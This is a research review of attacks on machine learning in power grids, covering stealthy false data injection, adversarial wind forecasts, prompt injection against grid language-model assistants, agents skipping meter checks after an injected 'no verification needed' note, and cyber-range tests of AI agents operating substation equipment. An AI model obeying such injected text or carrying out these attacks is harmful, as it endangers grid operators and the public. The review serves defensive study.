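Ozay, Esnaola and colleagues ran an early set of tests in *Machine Learning Methods for Attack Detection in the Smart Grid* (2015), training standard classifiers on simulated readings from test grids of 9, 57 and 118 buses. On the 57-bus grid, a form of logistic regression kept its accuracy and recall (the share of attacks it caught) above 0.9 however many meters the attacker controlled. The residual test caught more attacks as they spread to more meters, but it also flagged many untampered readings. The performance of another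 classifier, the support vector machine, changed abruptly at the point where undetectable attacks become possible, which on the 9-bus grid was when the attacker controlled 10 of the 18 readings.

The attacks in these tests were easy to spot. Ozay and colleagues drew the false values at random, with the same average and spread as the readings, whereas a careful attacker would make smaller changes with a purpose. They also gave an example of an attack that no such classifier could catch. If honest readings can be 2, 3, 4 or 5, an attacker who lowers a 3 and a 5 by one produces a 2 and a 4, which look the same as honest readings.

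Li and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the false data averaged 5% of the size of the genuine readings. Their neural network, trained on 30,000 simulated sets of readings from the 118-bus grid, was 98.9% accurate and caught 98.6% of attacks.

Even so, such a detector could raise too many false alarms in daily use. Half of the simulated sets contained attacks, so the two figures imply that it flagged about 0.8% of the attack-free sets. At that rate, a control room that collects a set of readings every four seconds, or 21,600 a day, would get roughly 170 false alarms daily. They would probably come in clusters, since consecutive sets are similar, but staff might still learn to ignore them.

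### Altered inputs that still obey the grid equations

The evasion method in the first section moves each input in the direction given by the detector's gradient. On a grid, that would usually break the agreement between readings and set off the residual test, so Li and colleagues added a constraint. Their simulated attacker starts with a consistent false vector that the detector would catch and computes the gradient. The attacker drops the part of the gradient for meters outside their control, then adjusts the rest so that the total false data still has the form Hc. They repeat this until the detector accepts the readings or they reach a limit on the number of steps, which matters because a control room typically refreshes its readings every two to four seconds.

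The attacker has white-box access to the detector, knows H and controls 75 to 90 of the 186 meters. The table gives the share of attacks that the detector still caught, with ranges covering three step sizes.

| Meters controlled | Undefended detector | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9% | 5.9–15% |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9% | 43.1–47.2% |
| 85 | 3.9–7.0% | 61.0–63.9% |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9% | 62.2–69.3% |

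The fall from 98.6% is large for the undefended detector, but getting past it required an extra change between about half and nearly all of the size of the final false data. An attacker who wants a particular false estimate, for example to shift the electricity price at one location, may therefore end up with quite a different one. This matters much less to an attacker who only wants the estimate to be wrong.

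### Adversarial training and random padding

Adversarial training helped, as the table shows, except against the attacker with 75 meters. It also made successful attacks stray further from their starting point. With 90 meters and the largest step size, the extra change grew from about 110 to almost 1,500 in the paper's units. The total false data also grew, so an attacker who only wants a large error could still benefit from the attacks that get through. Training took around 650 seconds instead of 10, because each artificial attack has to satisfy the grid equations. That is manageable on this grid, but Li and colleagues doubt that it would scale to large systems.

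Researchers working on radio controllers disagreed about distillation, and it did badly here. The distilled detectors never caught more than 58% of the altered attacks and usually caught far fewer. Li and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise altered attacks, but it never learned to do so reliably. Their explanation is that an altered attack is itself an ordinary false data injection, so nothing distinguishes it.

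Their proposed defense adds zeros to the start and end of the list of readings, split at random, before the detector sees it. An attacker who designs a change for one arrangement will therefore usually face another. Ten added zeros allow eleven arrangements, so if each change worked only for the arrangement it was designed for, the detector should catch 1 − 1/11, or 91%, of altered attacks. In the simulations, the detection rate rose markedly but did not follow the formula, because some changes also worked for other arrangements. An attacker could look for changes that work for many of them.

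Padding also lowered the detector's everyday accuracy to about 96% and its recall on unaltered attacks to about 95%, which implies that the detector flags about 3% of genuine readings. On the same four-second schedule, that is about 650 false alarms a day instead of 170.

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023) tested a revised version of padding on grids of 14 to 300 buses and reported favourable results. They also found that an attacker with about 4% of the meters could seriously reduce a detector's accuracy. However, their attacks consist of different kinds of added noise, and they describe no step that keeps the altered readings consistent with H, so the residual test might catch some of the attacks before a learned detector had to.

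### Generated attack data

Detectors learn from examples of attacks, but real examples are rare, and grid companies treat their measurements as commercially sensitive. Researchers have therefore used generative models, which learn the patterns in a set of examples and produce new ones, though the same models could also help an attacker.

*GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) compared 20 generative models on three simulated grids. On the 14-bus linear grid, at least 86.6% of every model's output passed the residual test, and for most models all of it did. On the 30-bus grid, eight of the ten models with built-in physical rules at first did much worse, and some passed less than 2% of the time. These models applied the rules to rescaled data, and converting the results back to real units made the readings inconsistent with one another.

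A single calculation repaired the generated vectors by replacing each one with the nearest vector of the form Hc. After that, the vectors from all ten models passed the residual test every time. The 2009 result and a full copy of H were therefore enough to defeat the test without generative AI. The models can add false data that looks normal to a learned detector.

How many generated attacks a detector catches depends heavily on the grid. Razzaque and Hira used a detector trained to reproduce normal sequences of readings, which flags those it reproduces badly. It caught all the generated attacks on the 30-bus linear grid and almost all on the 14-bus one. On a 14-bus grid with a more realistic alternating-current model, it missed between 23.6% and 93.5% of attacks, depending on which model generated them. In the worst case it flagged only 6.5% of attacks, little more than the roughly 5% of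 genuine readings that its threshold flags by design. Attacks from models with built-in physical rules were caught more often on this grid, because those rules came from the linear approximation and left traces in the data.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) reports a more worrying result for operators, because its attacker has only limited knowledge of the system. The model learns from past readings of the grid's sensors how power, angles and voltages move together, and it changes only the channels the attacker has compromised. Ten learned detectors missed 84% of its attacks on average. About 83% passed a standard residual test, and 86% passed a version that looks for the single worst reading. The attacks also distorted the estimated distribution of demand by 22% on average. The results are simulated, but they come from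 a full alternating-current estimator.

An attack that passes 83% of the time may still be hard to sustain. If sets of readings were independent, the chance of passing ten in a row would be about 16%, and ten sets take less than a minute. Consecutive readings are not independent, so the real chance is probably higher. An operator might also dismiss a single alarm as a faulty meter.

### Detectors for substation messages and relays

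Some newer detectors work inside the substation, before any reading reaches the control room. Devices there exchange urgent messages, such as a command to open a breaker, using a protocol called GOOSE that has no built-in encryption or authentication. In this setting, researchers also use "false data injection" to mean deleting, changing or adding messages, a meaning unrelated to the equation a = Hc.

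Each message carries two counters, one that increases when the reported condition changes and one that increases each time the same report is repeated. Repeats come quickly after a change and then less and less often. A forged message may have the wrong count or arrive at the wrong time, and a protocol-aware detector looks for these errors. Engineers usually have to design these checks by hand.

In *FDIFormer*, Wijethunga, Ul Hassan and Sohrabi (2026) tried to avoid designing features by hand. They turned groups of five messages into text and trained small language models on them, using a public set of 46,551 messages from three substation devices. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their best model scored 0.595, compared with 0.604 for a conventional method with 36 hand-designed features. The language model therefore saved design work but did not improve detection. Its score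 may also be too high, because the text given to the model included a hint about the type of behaviour to expect. If the hint reveals anything about whether a message group is an attack, a real substation could not supply it.

*Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (Saber, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher scores on a different task. It studied a relay that compares the current entering a large transformer with the current leaving it, and disconnects the transformer if they differ. An attacker who falsifies the measurements could make the relay disconnect healthy equipment. The researchers wrote 192 current values out as text and trained three versions of small language models to tell attacks from genuine faults. The best, DistilBERT, caught 97.62% of attacks, mistook no genuine fault for an attack, and took less than 6 milliseconds.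 Two ordinary neural networks caught 96.98% and 96.48% of attacks.

The published accuracy figures imply roughly 700 attacks in the test set, so the language model beat the better of the two ordinary networks by only four or five attacks. The simulated cases were also very similar, with every generator producing between 350 and 360 megawatts, and the researchers split them at random between training and testing. Wijethunga and colleagues tested on scenarios that were not in the training data, which may explain part of the difference in scores between the two studies.

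A detector on a relay also creates a new risk. In the design of Saber and colleagues, the detector can block the command to disconnect the transformer when it detects a suspected attack, so an attacker who made a real fault look like an attack could keep a damaged transformer connected. This risk is inferred from the design. Saber and colleagues tested robustness to noise, changes in the wording of the text and combined attacks on the measurements, but not to inputs crafted to fool the model.

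### How realistic the assumptions are

Most of this research assumes the attacker has a copy of H. Operators keep H confidential, but secrecy gives limited protection because an attacker can learn from the readings themselves. In the triangle, every untampered set of readings follows the rule that the third equals the first minus the second, and anyone who records enough readings can discover this rule without a map of the grid. According to Li and colleagues, other researchers have built attacks using incomplete knowledge of H, and using statistical analysis of measurements with no knowledge of H. The attacker still has to record readings from many meters over time, and the rules change whenever the operator switches a line in or out.

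How much knowledge an attacker needs remains unclear. Razzaque and Hira gave their generative models varying shares of H, from none to all of it. They report in their abstract that less knowledge makes attacks less stealthy. Their measurements do not fit this well, since the generated data generally moved further from the reference data as the models received more of H. The models had also learned from example attacks beforehand, so the setting without H does not represent an attacker who starts with no information.

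Control of many meters is the more demanding assumption. Breaking into 75 devices spread over a region would take a large operation. Control is more plausible if the attacker reaches a point that many meters' readings pass through, such as a communication network or a control-room server. But an attacker with that much access may be able to send commands directly, and would then not need to falsify readings.

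The linear model also makes the attack look easier than it is. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (Sayghe, Hu and colleagues, 2020), it ignores line resistance, assumes small differences in voltage angle, fixes all voltage magnitudes at their normal level and covers only active power, the part that does useful work. The full model is z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. To leave the residual unchanged, the attacker must add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the measurements. This amount depends on the present state of the grid as well as its layout.

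The difference hardly matters for small attacks. If the flows in the triangle follow the sine of the angle difference, as they do on a line without resistance, the linear attack of 0.1 makes the third reading wrong by only about 0.00002. An attack of 0.5 makes it wrong by 0.035, which the example threshold would just catch. A real estimator also checks voltages and reactive power, the part that flows back and forth without doing work, so an attacker would have more readings to match.

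Local distribution grids could be easier targets. Sayghe and colleagues say they have few meters, some read only every 15 minutes or less often, so operators fill the gaps with load forecasts and historical data. Where there are no spare readings, the residual is always zero, so any false value passes the check. An attacker could also distort the estimate by manipulating the forecasts.

Nearly all the test data is synthetic. The standard test grids are public models, and researchers simulate them to generate attack-free readings. Razzaque and Hira had no field recordings either, because of commercial confidentiality. They also found an error behind earlier claims of more than 90% success on the 30-bus grid. The attack-free readings and the attacks were in different units, a mismatch of about 1,600 times that made the residual threshold meaningless. Some published success rates may therefore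 be weak evidence even about the simulated grid.

### Whether it has happened

None of these works cites a real attack that deceived a grid's state estimator in this way, 17 years after Liu and colleagues described it. Razzaque and Hira open with three real cases: the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, the Industroyer2 malware used against Ukrainian substations in 2022, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure. These show that capable attackers target energy systems, but none is known to have involved false data that passed the residual test.

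The evidence for false data injection against state estimation, and for evading learned detectors while doing so, comes from mathematical proof and simulation. No case in the field has been publicly confirmed, but that is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare. A successful attack would leave readings that look normal, and a utility that discovered one might not disclose it. However, an attack that led operators to a seriously wrong decision would probably prompt an investigation.

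## Misleading grid forecasts, learned controllers and language-model assistants

Operators have no equivalent of the residual test for a forecast, so they learn that it was wrong only as the forecast hour approaches. Forecasting is also the clearest case of grid companies using machine learning.

### Attacks on wind forecasts

Wind power forecasts depend on data from outside the grid company, mainly a weather service's predictions of wind speed. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) altered those predictions to attack two neural networks that each forecast hourly output for the next eight hours. They assumed the attacker had white-box access.

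One network forecasts the output of a single wind farm from the farm's output over the past 12 hours and the predicted wind speed at its location for each of the next eight hours. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of ten Australian farms. The other forecasts all onshore wind power in Germany. It is an image-recognition network that uses five hourly weather maps for each hour it forecasts. Each map has 100 by 85 points, spaced 10 kilometres apart.

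The attacker could change each wind speed by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The researchers chose this cap because, on the power curve of a common German turbine, such a change never alters output by more than 10% of capacity. The table gives the typical forecast error as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Model | Training | No attack | Random noise | Designed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
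| Single farm | Ordinary | 12.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| Single farm | Adversarial | 13.2% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| All Germany | Ordinary | 5.2% | 5.2% | 46.2% |
| All Germany | Adversarial | 6.2% | 6.2% | 7.8% |

The national model was more accurate than the single-farm model without an attack, but it lost this advantage under attack. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains the difference, and the square-root rule from the toy interference classifier supports this explanation. The national model's five maps contain 42,500 wind speeds, so in a linear model a coordinated change would have about 200 times the effect of random noise. For the single-farm model, which uses eight wind speeds, the ratio is about three. Some real forecasting systems also use maps of pressure, temperature and humidity, which would give the attacker still more inputs.

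To raise the national error from 5.2% to 46.2%, the attack must have moved the forecast by at least 41% of capacity on average. The altered wind could not have changed the real turbines' output by more than 10%. An operator could therefore run the same maps through a simple power-curve calculation and question any forecast that differs greatly from the result. The study did not test this check, which would not catch a smaller attack.

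A wildly wrong forecast is easy to spot, so the researchers also tried to make the models predict a particular shape, such as steadily rising output or a zigzag. They measured success partly with

score = exp(1 − d₀ / d₁)

where d₀ is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's target before the attack, and d₁ the distance after it. A score of 1 means the attack got no closer, and halving the distance gives 0.37. They combined this with a similar score for lost accuracy. The national model scored 0.01 or less on all four target shapes, so the attacker could draw almost any forecast. The single-farm models scored at least 0.86. In the example the researchers show, the attacker had to change the wind speeds by 20 times the cap before the forecast followed the target.

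Adversarial training raised the national model's scores to between 0.69 and 0.79, although some individual attacks still worked. It also increased the everyday error by about a fifth. The operator would have to accept that larger error every day for protection against an attack that nobody is known to have carried out. Training and testing also used the same basic attack method, so a different method might be more effective against the model.

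All of this was simulated using real weather and production data. The researchers argue, but do not demonstrate, that an attacker could gain the necessary access, because many forecasting models take public data that hackers could corrupt and future markets in energy data could spread false inputs. An attacker would have to change the maps at the weather service or on the way to the forecaster.

### From a wrong forecast to cost and reserves

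Scaled to Germany's 2021 wind capacity of 63.9 gigawatts, the attack would raise the typical forecast error from about 3 gigawatts to about 30. Heinrich and colleagues warn of high costs and unstable grids but do not simulate either.

In a hypothetical example, a grid operator expects 40 gigawatts of demand and 10 gigawatts of wind power, and holds 3 gigawatts in reserve.

| Wind forecast | Scheduled from other plants | Result when the wind supplies 10 |
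|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 30 | Balanced, with 3 in reserve |
| 12 | 28 | Reserve covers the gap of 2, leaving 1 for a real breakdown |
| 14 | 26 | Reserve runs out, and the operator is still 1 short |
| 6 | 34 | 4 too much, so the operator pays plants it did not need |

An attack that lowers the wind forecast costs money but leaves customers connected. One that raises it threatens supply only if the error exceeds the reserve and the operator cannot find more power in time. For demand forecasts, the directions are reversed. Heinrich and colleagues report that Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang analysed in 2019 how an attacker could bias load forecasts in a chosen direction. A trader could also profit from knowing which way the market's forecast is wrong.

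Operators have several defences against a misleading forecast. Many buy forecasts from more than one supplier and blend them, and they see wind farms' actual output in real time. Forecast errors also build up over hours, which gives staff time to respond. The national model uses only weather maps as input, so recent production cannot correct it, but staff who compare its forecasts for the last few hours with metered output would quickly notice an error of 30 gigawatts.

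Blending forecasts from several suppliers gives less protection than it appears to if they all use the same weather service. An altered weather map would then push several forecasts in the same direction, and their agreement would falsely reassure the operator. Reserves also give limited protection, because operators size them largely on past errors, none of which were deliberate. Even so, only argument supports the claim that a false forecast could lead to lost supply.

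### Power-quality classifiers

Power-quality recognition classifies disturbances in the electricity supply, such as brief voltage dips and distorted waveforms, which can help operators find failing equipment before it breaks. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, Yize Chen and colleagues were the first to ask whether attackers could mislead power-quality classifiers and models of building energy use.

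A misled classifier might label a damaging distortion as harmless, or lead operators to send a repair crew to the wrong place. The harm would be slow, and protection relays would still disconnect a faulty line because they measure current and voltage independently.

Attacks on these classifiers are easy to overrate because researchers can edit a model's inputs directly, which attackers often cannot do. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, treats this constraint as a central difficulty. For most models, software first turns raw signals into features, such as averages or counts. An attacker can use the model's gradient to find which features to change, but then has to find a real signal or message that produces those features, and there may not be one.

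The thesis takes four conditions for a realistic attack from research on malicious software. The attacker must be able to make the change with the means available, the altered object must still do what the attacker wants, the change must survive the processing before the model, and the result must look plausible. On a grid, the result must also obey the laws of electricity and the rules of the communication protocol.

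Suppose a classifier reads a voltage waveform sample by sample. An attacker who controls a large factory load can distort the waveform by switching the load on and off, but cannot set each sample separately. An attacker who has broken into the link between the meter and the classifier can set every sample, but could also delete the report or forge the classifier's answer.

In a thesis, Sánchez Collado poisoned the training data of a power-quality classifier from earlier open-source work, in one attack to cause particular mistakes and in another to make the classifier unreliable in general. The second attack changed the features directly, so it does not show that anyone could produce the signals behind them. The evidence on power quality comes from simulation, even though the institute has a laboratory with real substation equipment. For a different target, an intrusion detector in a substation,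 the thesis did define a way for an outside attacker to reach the system, through false satellite time signals.

The thesis's main concern is explanation software, which shows engineers how much each input contributed to a model's answer. Auditors may ask for it, and the EU's AI Act requires transparency for high-risk systems. It can also help an attacker. In a linear model with independent inputs, one common method gives input i the contribution

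φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the current value and x̄ᵢ the average value. In the toy interference classifier, suppose the average share of failed data blocks is 0.10. The honest value of 0.60 then has a contribution of 1.5, and anyone who knows the average can divide by 0.50 and recover the weight of 3. Sánchez Collado found that attacks guided by explanations needed smaller changes than unguided ones. Operators can limit the risk by restricting who sees the explanations, as they would for the model itself.

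The wider literature is hard to check. The thesis reviews 34 papers on attacks against learned models in grids, and only six (18%) came with source code, compared with 39% of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Only one paper's code ran without changes, and Sánchez Collado had co-written that paper.

### Learned voltage control

A classifier only informs people, but a controller acts. Where solar panels send power back along a distribution line, the voltage at the far end is roughly

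V ≈ V₀ + R × P − X × Q

V₀ is the voltage at the substation, R and X are the resistance and reactance of the line, P is the solar power flowing back, and Q is the reactive power that the solar plants' inverters (the electronics that connect panels to the grid) absorb to hold the voltage down. All values are fractions of the normal level. With V₀ = 1.02, R = 0.025, P = 1.5, X = 0.03 and Q = 0.5, the voltage is 1.0425, inside the usual American limit of 1.05. If false readings show the controller a low voltage, it may stop the inverters absorbing reactive power. Q then falls to zero and the voltage rises to 1.0575, above the limit.

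A fixed rule would make the same mistake if one meter reported a low enough value. A learned controller that reads many meters may be more vulnerable, because small coordinated changes can add up, as they do with weather maps. Sánchez Collado cites a handful of papers that attack controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but most of the literature concerns other kinds of model. These controllers are still a research method, so for now the attacks have almost no commercial targets.

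As a physical safeguard, inverters typically measure the voltage at their own terminals and disconnect when it stays too high, which protects equipment but reduces solar output. An operator can also restrict a learned controller to a safe range of settings, which works as long as the limits do not depend on the same false readings.

Learned models that advise on the security of a whole transmission grid would have wider effects. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples. The European iTesla project built a tool that uses decision trees to predict whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, and researchers validated a similar method on the Entergy system in New Orleans. If such a model classified a fragile state as safe, operators might run the grid without enough backup. The projects show that grid companies want these tools, but not that control rooms rely on them. A slower full simulation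 can also check the model's prediction.

### Text that misleads an assistant

In a prompt injection attack, a language model follows instructions contained in text that it should treat as information. The attacker does not need gradients or knowledge of the model's weights.

Li, Yang and Sun, three of the researchers who proposed random padding for grid detectors, tested whether added instructions could change language models' answers on grid tasks. In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid* (2024), they gave five models 423 short messages from public news and asked whether each one reported an incident at a renewable-energy site. They then added a sentence or two to each message, telling the model that this was a special case and that it should answer "yes", answer "no", or reverse its answer. The table shows the models' accuracy.

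| Model | Original messages | Told to answer "yes" | Told to answer "no" | Told to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 47.7% | 52.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 48.9% | 52.2% | 43.4% |
| Llama 3 | 88.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.1% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 35.0% |

The attack succeeded completely in the "no" column, where the models missed every incident. Their accuracy was still 52.2% because that share of the messages reported no incident. Only Gemini clearly resisted the attack, and only in the "yes" column, where it still rejected about a fifth of the messages without an incident.

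The risk depends more on the attacker's access than these figures indicate. Anyone can send a message containing instructions to a public inbox, but the instructions change the answer only for that message. To hide a genuine report of a fallen turbine blade, the attacker would have to alter someone else's message on its way to the utility. Raising a false alarm is easier, but a false report without added instructions would also do that. The utility has other sources, including its own measurements and customer calls, so the likely harm is a slower response.

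In a second test, the models acted as control-centre assistants. Their instructions contained data about utilities' meters and told them to use it only for summaries. All five refused 100 direct requests for the raw data, but disclosed it in all 100 attempts when Li and colleagues reworded the request. The data were public statistics, so no secrets leaked. A real assistant, however, might hold the layout of the grid, which an attacker needs to build false data that passes the residual test. An operator can avoid this by giving the assistant only the data that its user is allowed to see, since the instruction did not prevent disclosure when the request was reworded.

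These tests used real language models in simulated applications. The models are now old, and none could check a message against another source or take an action.

### Agents and checkers that share their evidence

In newer designs, a language model acts as an agent that calls calculation software and proposes changes to the grid. A program outside the language model, called a gate, approves or blocks each proposal, usually after running it through a computer model of the network (a twin). *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) examines how much protection such a gate gives when the agent and the twin rely on the same false data.

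Suppose an agent and a gate are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.25% of the time. But if four of those five percentage points come from false data that both read, both are wrong at least 4% of the time, which is at least 16 times as often. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Xia simulated a distribution line with 26 solar plants and 1,654 requests to let some of them export more power. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere above 1.05 times its normal level. The attacker controlled the data that the solar plants report through their vendors' cloud services. This is plausible because the security firm Forescout disclosed 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large vendors in 2025, though an attacker would need more than a vulnerability to control every plant on a line.

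Distribution grids have few spare measurements, so the state estimate follows each solar plant's reading almost exactly. For the typical plant, only 1% of a false change in reported power showed up in that reading's residual. The attacker could therefore make the voltage look lower than it was without setting off the usual tests. The agent would then calculate that the grid had room for more solar power, and the gate's check would give the same result.

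Xia's alternative takes voltage readings from smart meters near the solar plants, which the attacker does not control, and recalculates the result from them:

y + Δv ≤ 1.05

Here y is the meter's reading and Δv is the voltage rise that the twin predicts. If the true voltage is 1.043, the false estimate is 1.030 and the predicted rise is 0.012, the ordinary gate calculates 1.042 and approves the change. The independent check calculates 1.055 and rejects it. The gate can also apply part of the change first and compare the measured rise with the prediction.

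| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Twin and residual tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Limit rechecked with voltages from the attacked channel | 82% | 18% |
| Four smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Limit recalculated from four smart meters | 3% | 21% |
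| Same, with a partial trial first | 3% | 22% |

A stricter gate helped little because it checked the wrong number. How the independent readings were used also mattered. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimator, they corrected only about 16% of the attacker's shift, because the false readings outweighed them. At matched settings, the gate using that estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct check. The direct check also refused safe requests, but every request in the test lay within 1% of the limit, and the check would rarely refuse a safe one further away.

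The 3% figure applies to an attacker who designed the false data for the ordinary gate. An attacker who targeted the new gate got 87% of unsafe requests through by making the twin underestimate how far the voltage would rise. Xia blocked this attack by calculating the rise from the operator's own settings instead of the plants' reports. An attacker who adapted again still got 20% through.

Unintentional errors can also defeat the check. If the records put a solar plant on the wrong one of the line's three phases (its separate conductors), the same error distorts both the twin and the interpretation of the meter readings. In such cases the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the full independent gate approved 12%.

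### How language-model agents behaved

Xia then put three Claude models in the agent's role, with tools for reading smart meters. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had, but without any gate they read the meters in 89–100% of cases, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack pushed the voltage over the limit. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved all of the unsafe requests.

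The agents' checks were voluntary, though, and text could stop the agents from making them. When the data included a note that no verification was needed, the smallest model approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. The middle one approved one after reading 12 meters, none of them where the twin predicted the largest rise. The largest was not misled. Li and colleagues found far more failures, but newer models may be only part of the reason for the difference, because here the note did not specify an answer and the agents could check the facts.

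Writing the checking rules into the agents' instructions did not reliably help. With the independent gate enforced, no unsafe request got through in 261 trials under attack. Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68–76% of the safe solar power requested, while the gate released 96% when it checked the trusting script's proposals.

In a later test, Xia offered the gate to two of the models as an optional tool. They used it in 93–100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all violations came from proposals that the gate had wrongly approved. A compulsory gate still protects against an agent that would never call it. A script that ignored the optional tool approved all 52 unsafe requests under attack.

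These are simulations of one line with one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks. The simulations follow the chain further than the forecast studies do, up to a voltage above its limit. The unsafe requests would have raised the voltage to between 1.0505 and 1.065 times normal, which could stress equipment or make solar plants disconnect but is far from a blackout.

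Such assistants are still in studies and early trials, and for now the main safeguard is a person who makes the decision. Xia's gate passes refused requests to a human operator, along with the check they failed. But an operator who approves an agent's proposal after looking at the same state estimate is relying on the same evidence as the agent and the twin. Human approval adds protection when the operator has another source to consult, such as a smart meter or a crew at the site, and the time to use it. Xia did not test human operators.

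## AI as the attacker's tool: what controlled tests show

Xia's agents read meters, ran calculations and proposed changes to a simulated grid. An agent that attacks a network works in the same way, with different software and a different goal. A person states the objective, and the language model chooses an action, such as scanning a network. A program carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches its limit, usually set in tokens (fragments of text, on average slightly shorter than a word).

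Researchers use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to measure safely what AI agents can do as attackers. Each range covers only some of the steps between gaining access and causing harm. The results depend heavily on where the agent starts, what software it has and whether anyone is defending the network.

### The Cooling Tower range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built Cooling Tower, a seven-step range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which never finished the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest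 models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not finish the range either, and that no model had at that point.

In May AISI tested a later saved version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. It also finished The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the early version. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

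Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 7% and 65%.

The test results could understate or overstate how well AI would do in real attacks. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the early version of Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. But the ranges are small, and the agent starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The tests therefore skip part of the access step and all of the human side of the safeguard step.

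AISI also tracks progress with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. However, only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the tasks can no longer be used to measure the strongest models precisely. They also test general hacking skills and don't cover industrial equipment.

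### Operating substation equipment

The early Mythos Preview got stuck before the industrial part of Cooling Tower, so that test didn't show whether a language model can operate grid equipment after gaining access to it. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, April 2026) tested this directly with 81 tasks on digital substations that follow IEC 61850, the international standard for communication between substation devices.

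The tasks are of three kinds:

- Thirty use configuration files from real hardware. The agent might have to count a relay's overcurrent protection functions, or compare versions of a file to find an unauthorised change.
- Thirty use recordings of network traffic. The agent might have to find the network address of a device that appears under different identifiers in two recordings.
- Twenty-one are live. The agent connects to an emulated substation device and has to read its data or change its state, for instance by opening a simulated circuit breaker.

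For the live tasks that change the device, the evaluator receives the device's actual state through a separate channel, so an agent cannot pass by merely claiming success.

Keppler and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano) and two open-weight models, which anyone can download (Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5). In one condition, the agents relied almost entirely on a general command line. In the other, they also had functions written for substation protocols, which let them read or change a value with a single call and get a structured reply. The table gives the success rates.

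| Model | Live tasks, command line | Live tasks, special functions | All tasks, command line | All tasks, special functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% | 69.8% | 89.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% | 67.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% | 69.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% | 36.3% | 56.5% |

The researchers report a rise from 58.1% to 77.8% with the special functions. The simple averages of the last two columns are higher, about 65% and 83%, so the reported figures probably cover a different mix of runs. The gain is 18 to 20 percentage points either way.

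The paper's text describes live tasks as the models' main weakness. Agents often tried to write to read-only values, and they did badly at high-impact tasks such as weakening a protection setting or faking a measurement. This seems to conflict with GPT-5.1's score of 98.1% on live tasks, its best result on any of the three kinds of task. The text probably describes pooled results, most of them from runs without the special functions. Two runs without the functions for every run with them would roughly produce GPT-5.1's pooled score of 86.4%, and the same ratio fits the pooled scores of Qwen3.5 and GPT-5 nano.

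The models therefore already knew enough about substations. They lacked a reliable way to format messages and keep track of a device's state, which ordinary programming could supply. The 60.1% figure offers little reassurance because an attacker with a competent programmer would not be limited to the command line, and stronger models have appeared since.

The benchmark is still far from an attack on a working substation. The live device runs real protocol software, so this counts as testbed evidence, but it lacks relay manufacturers' firmware. The breaker that the agent opens carries no electricity, and no operator sees it open. The agent is also given the device's address and told that its role is to test security. GPT-5.1's median run took 25 seconds and cost three cents, so most tasks test a single short step.

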